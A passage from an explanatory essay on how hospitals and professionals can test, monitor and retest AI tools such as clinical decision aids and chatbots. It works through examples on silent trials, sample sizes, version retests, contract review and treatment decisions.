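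If the tool works, a silent trial can put patients at risk by hiding useful alerts from clinicians. In the earlier Kenyan study, the tool ran silently for officers in the comparison group. It raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, but the officer could not see them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues judged that following the alerts might have prevented the death. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the trial short and having a separate clinician review the most serious alerts on the same day.

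It also can't show how staff will respond to the tool. At first, officers who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as officers who did not. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, to 12.7% afterwards. A hospital therefore needs a supervised pilot with some staff before giving the tool to everyone.

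Hospitals that want to do all this have little guidance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found silent trials vary greatly in their methods and measures.

### Monitoring and retesting

A test measures the tool's performance at one moment. Afterwards, the hospital needs to keep grading a random sample of cases, including ones nobody complained about, and to record how often staff reject the tool's advice. If staff reject it less often over time, the tool could have improved or staff could have stopped checking, and the hospital can tell which only from the graded sample.

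The sample has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. In a monthly sample of 50 cases, the expected number of errors rises from two to four, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 400, it rises from 16 to 32, which almost certainly isn't. The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it suspend the tool, because people who depend on it will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

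A new model version needs a new test. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment, because the findings apply to a particular version of GPT-4o. The cheapest method is to keep a set of cases, including every serious error the hospital has found so far, and run them through both versions. In an invented example with 300 cases, only the old version is right in 15 and only the new one is right in five. The new version is then probably worse at this task, even if it scores higher on public benchmarks. The hospital should add fresh cases regularly, or it may adjust its prompts until they suit only the old cases. If the vendor doesn't announce updates, the hospital has to repeat the test on a schedule.

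The time spent on testing has to be subtracted from the time the tool saves. If experts need 20 minutes to grade a case, a test of 300 cases takes 100 hours. The firm in the earlier example, which saves 250 hours on 1,000 cases, would recover that time after 400 cases. But if the firm handled 1,000 cases a year and the vendor replaced the model three times in that year, full retests would take 300 hours, more than the tool saves. To reduce testing time, a small practice could share tests with others that do the same work, or buy a product whose version stays fixed for a year.

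Not much is known about how well organisations do any of this. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how they monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI in routine practice.

### A letter, a set of contracts and a treatment

Before using a tool for a task, a professional or her employer can ask:

- Does it save time after checking, or make the work better?
- What would a missed error cost, who would bear it, and could anyone undo it?
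- Can she detect errors quickly, including things the tool has left out?
- Has anyone tested this version on cases like hers?
- How good is the work without it?

The time saved is usually reason enough to use the tool for drafting a letter. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter confirming what she and a client agreed at a meeting. Writing it herself would take 15 minutes, and checking the draft against her notes takes five. She was at the meeting, so she can spot both errors and omissions, and a short second letter can correct most of what she misses. She doesn't need to test the tool formally, provided that her firm allows her to enter the client's information. She should still check any date or sum of money separately. She should also look up any deadline for bringing a claim, because the harm from getting it wrong can far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

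Contract review needs more care because the tool can miss a clause. Suppose a company is buying another, and its lawyer has to search 200 contracts for every one that the other party can cancel if the business changes hands. Reading a contract takes 30 minutes and checking the clauses the tool found in it takes ten, so the tool could save about 67 hours.

To look for missed clauses, the lawyer could read in full the 20 most valuable contracts, where a missed clause would do the most damage, and a random 60 of the other 180. She would still save about 40 of the 67 hours. If the tool missed nothing in the 60, the rule of three puts its rate of missed clauses below about 5%, so up to six of the remaining 120 contracts might contain one. If sorting out a missed clause later would take five hours, those six would probably take at most 30 hours, and the tool would still save time. If one missed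 clause could wreck the purchase, she should read all 200 contracts herself and use the tool as a second reader. That would save no time, but the tool might catch a clause she had overlooked.

Saving time rarely justifies using the tool to choose a treatment. Suppose a physician must decide whether a frail patient with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner, which lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. A chatbot might save the physician ten minutes of reading, but a wrong choice could disable or kill the patient. She can check the facts the chatbot cites but can't know in advance whether this patient will have a stroke. Her hospital may have tested the chatbot on few patients this frail. The choice also depends on which risk the patient fears more.

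The tool may still be worth using to improve the decision. The physician can write down her own view, then give the chatbot the case without that view and look into any disagreement. This will probably take longer than deciding alone, as it did in the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, but a few extra minutes are worthwhile if the chatbot mentions a drug interaction that she had forgotten. If she works in a remote clinic, cannot reach a specialist and has no time to read the guidelines, the alternative is her own unaided guess. A tool that has done well on similar patients could then be the safer choice, even though she can check less of its advice.
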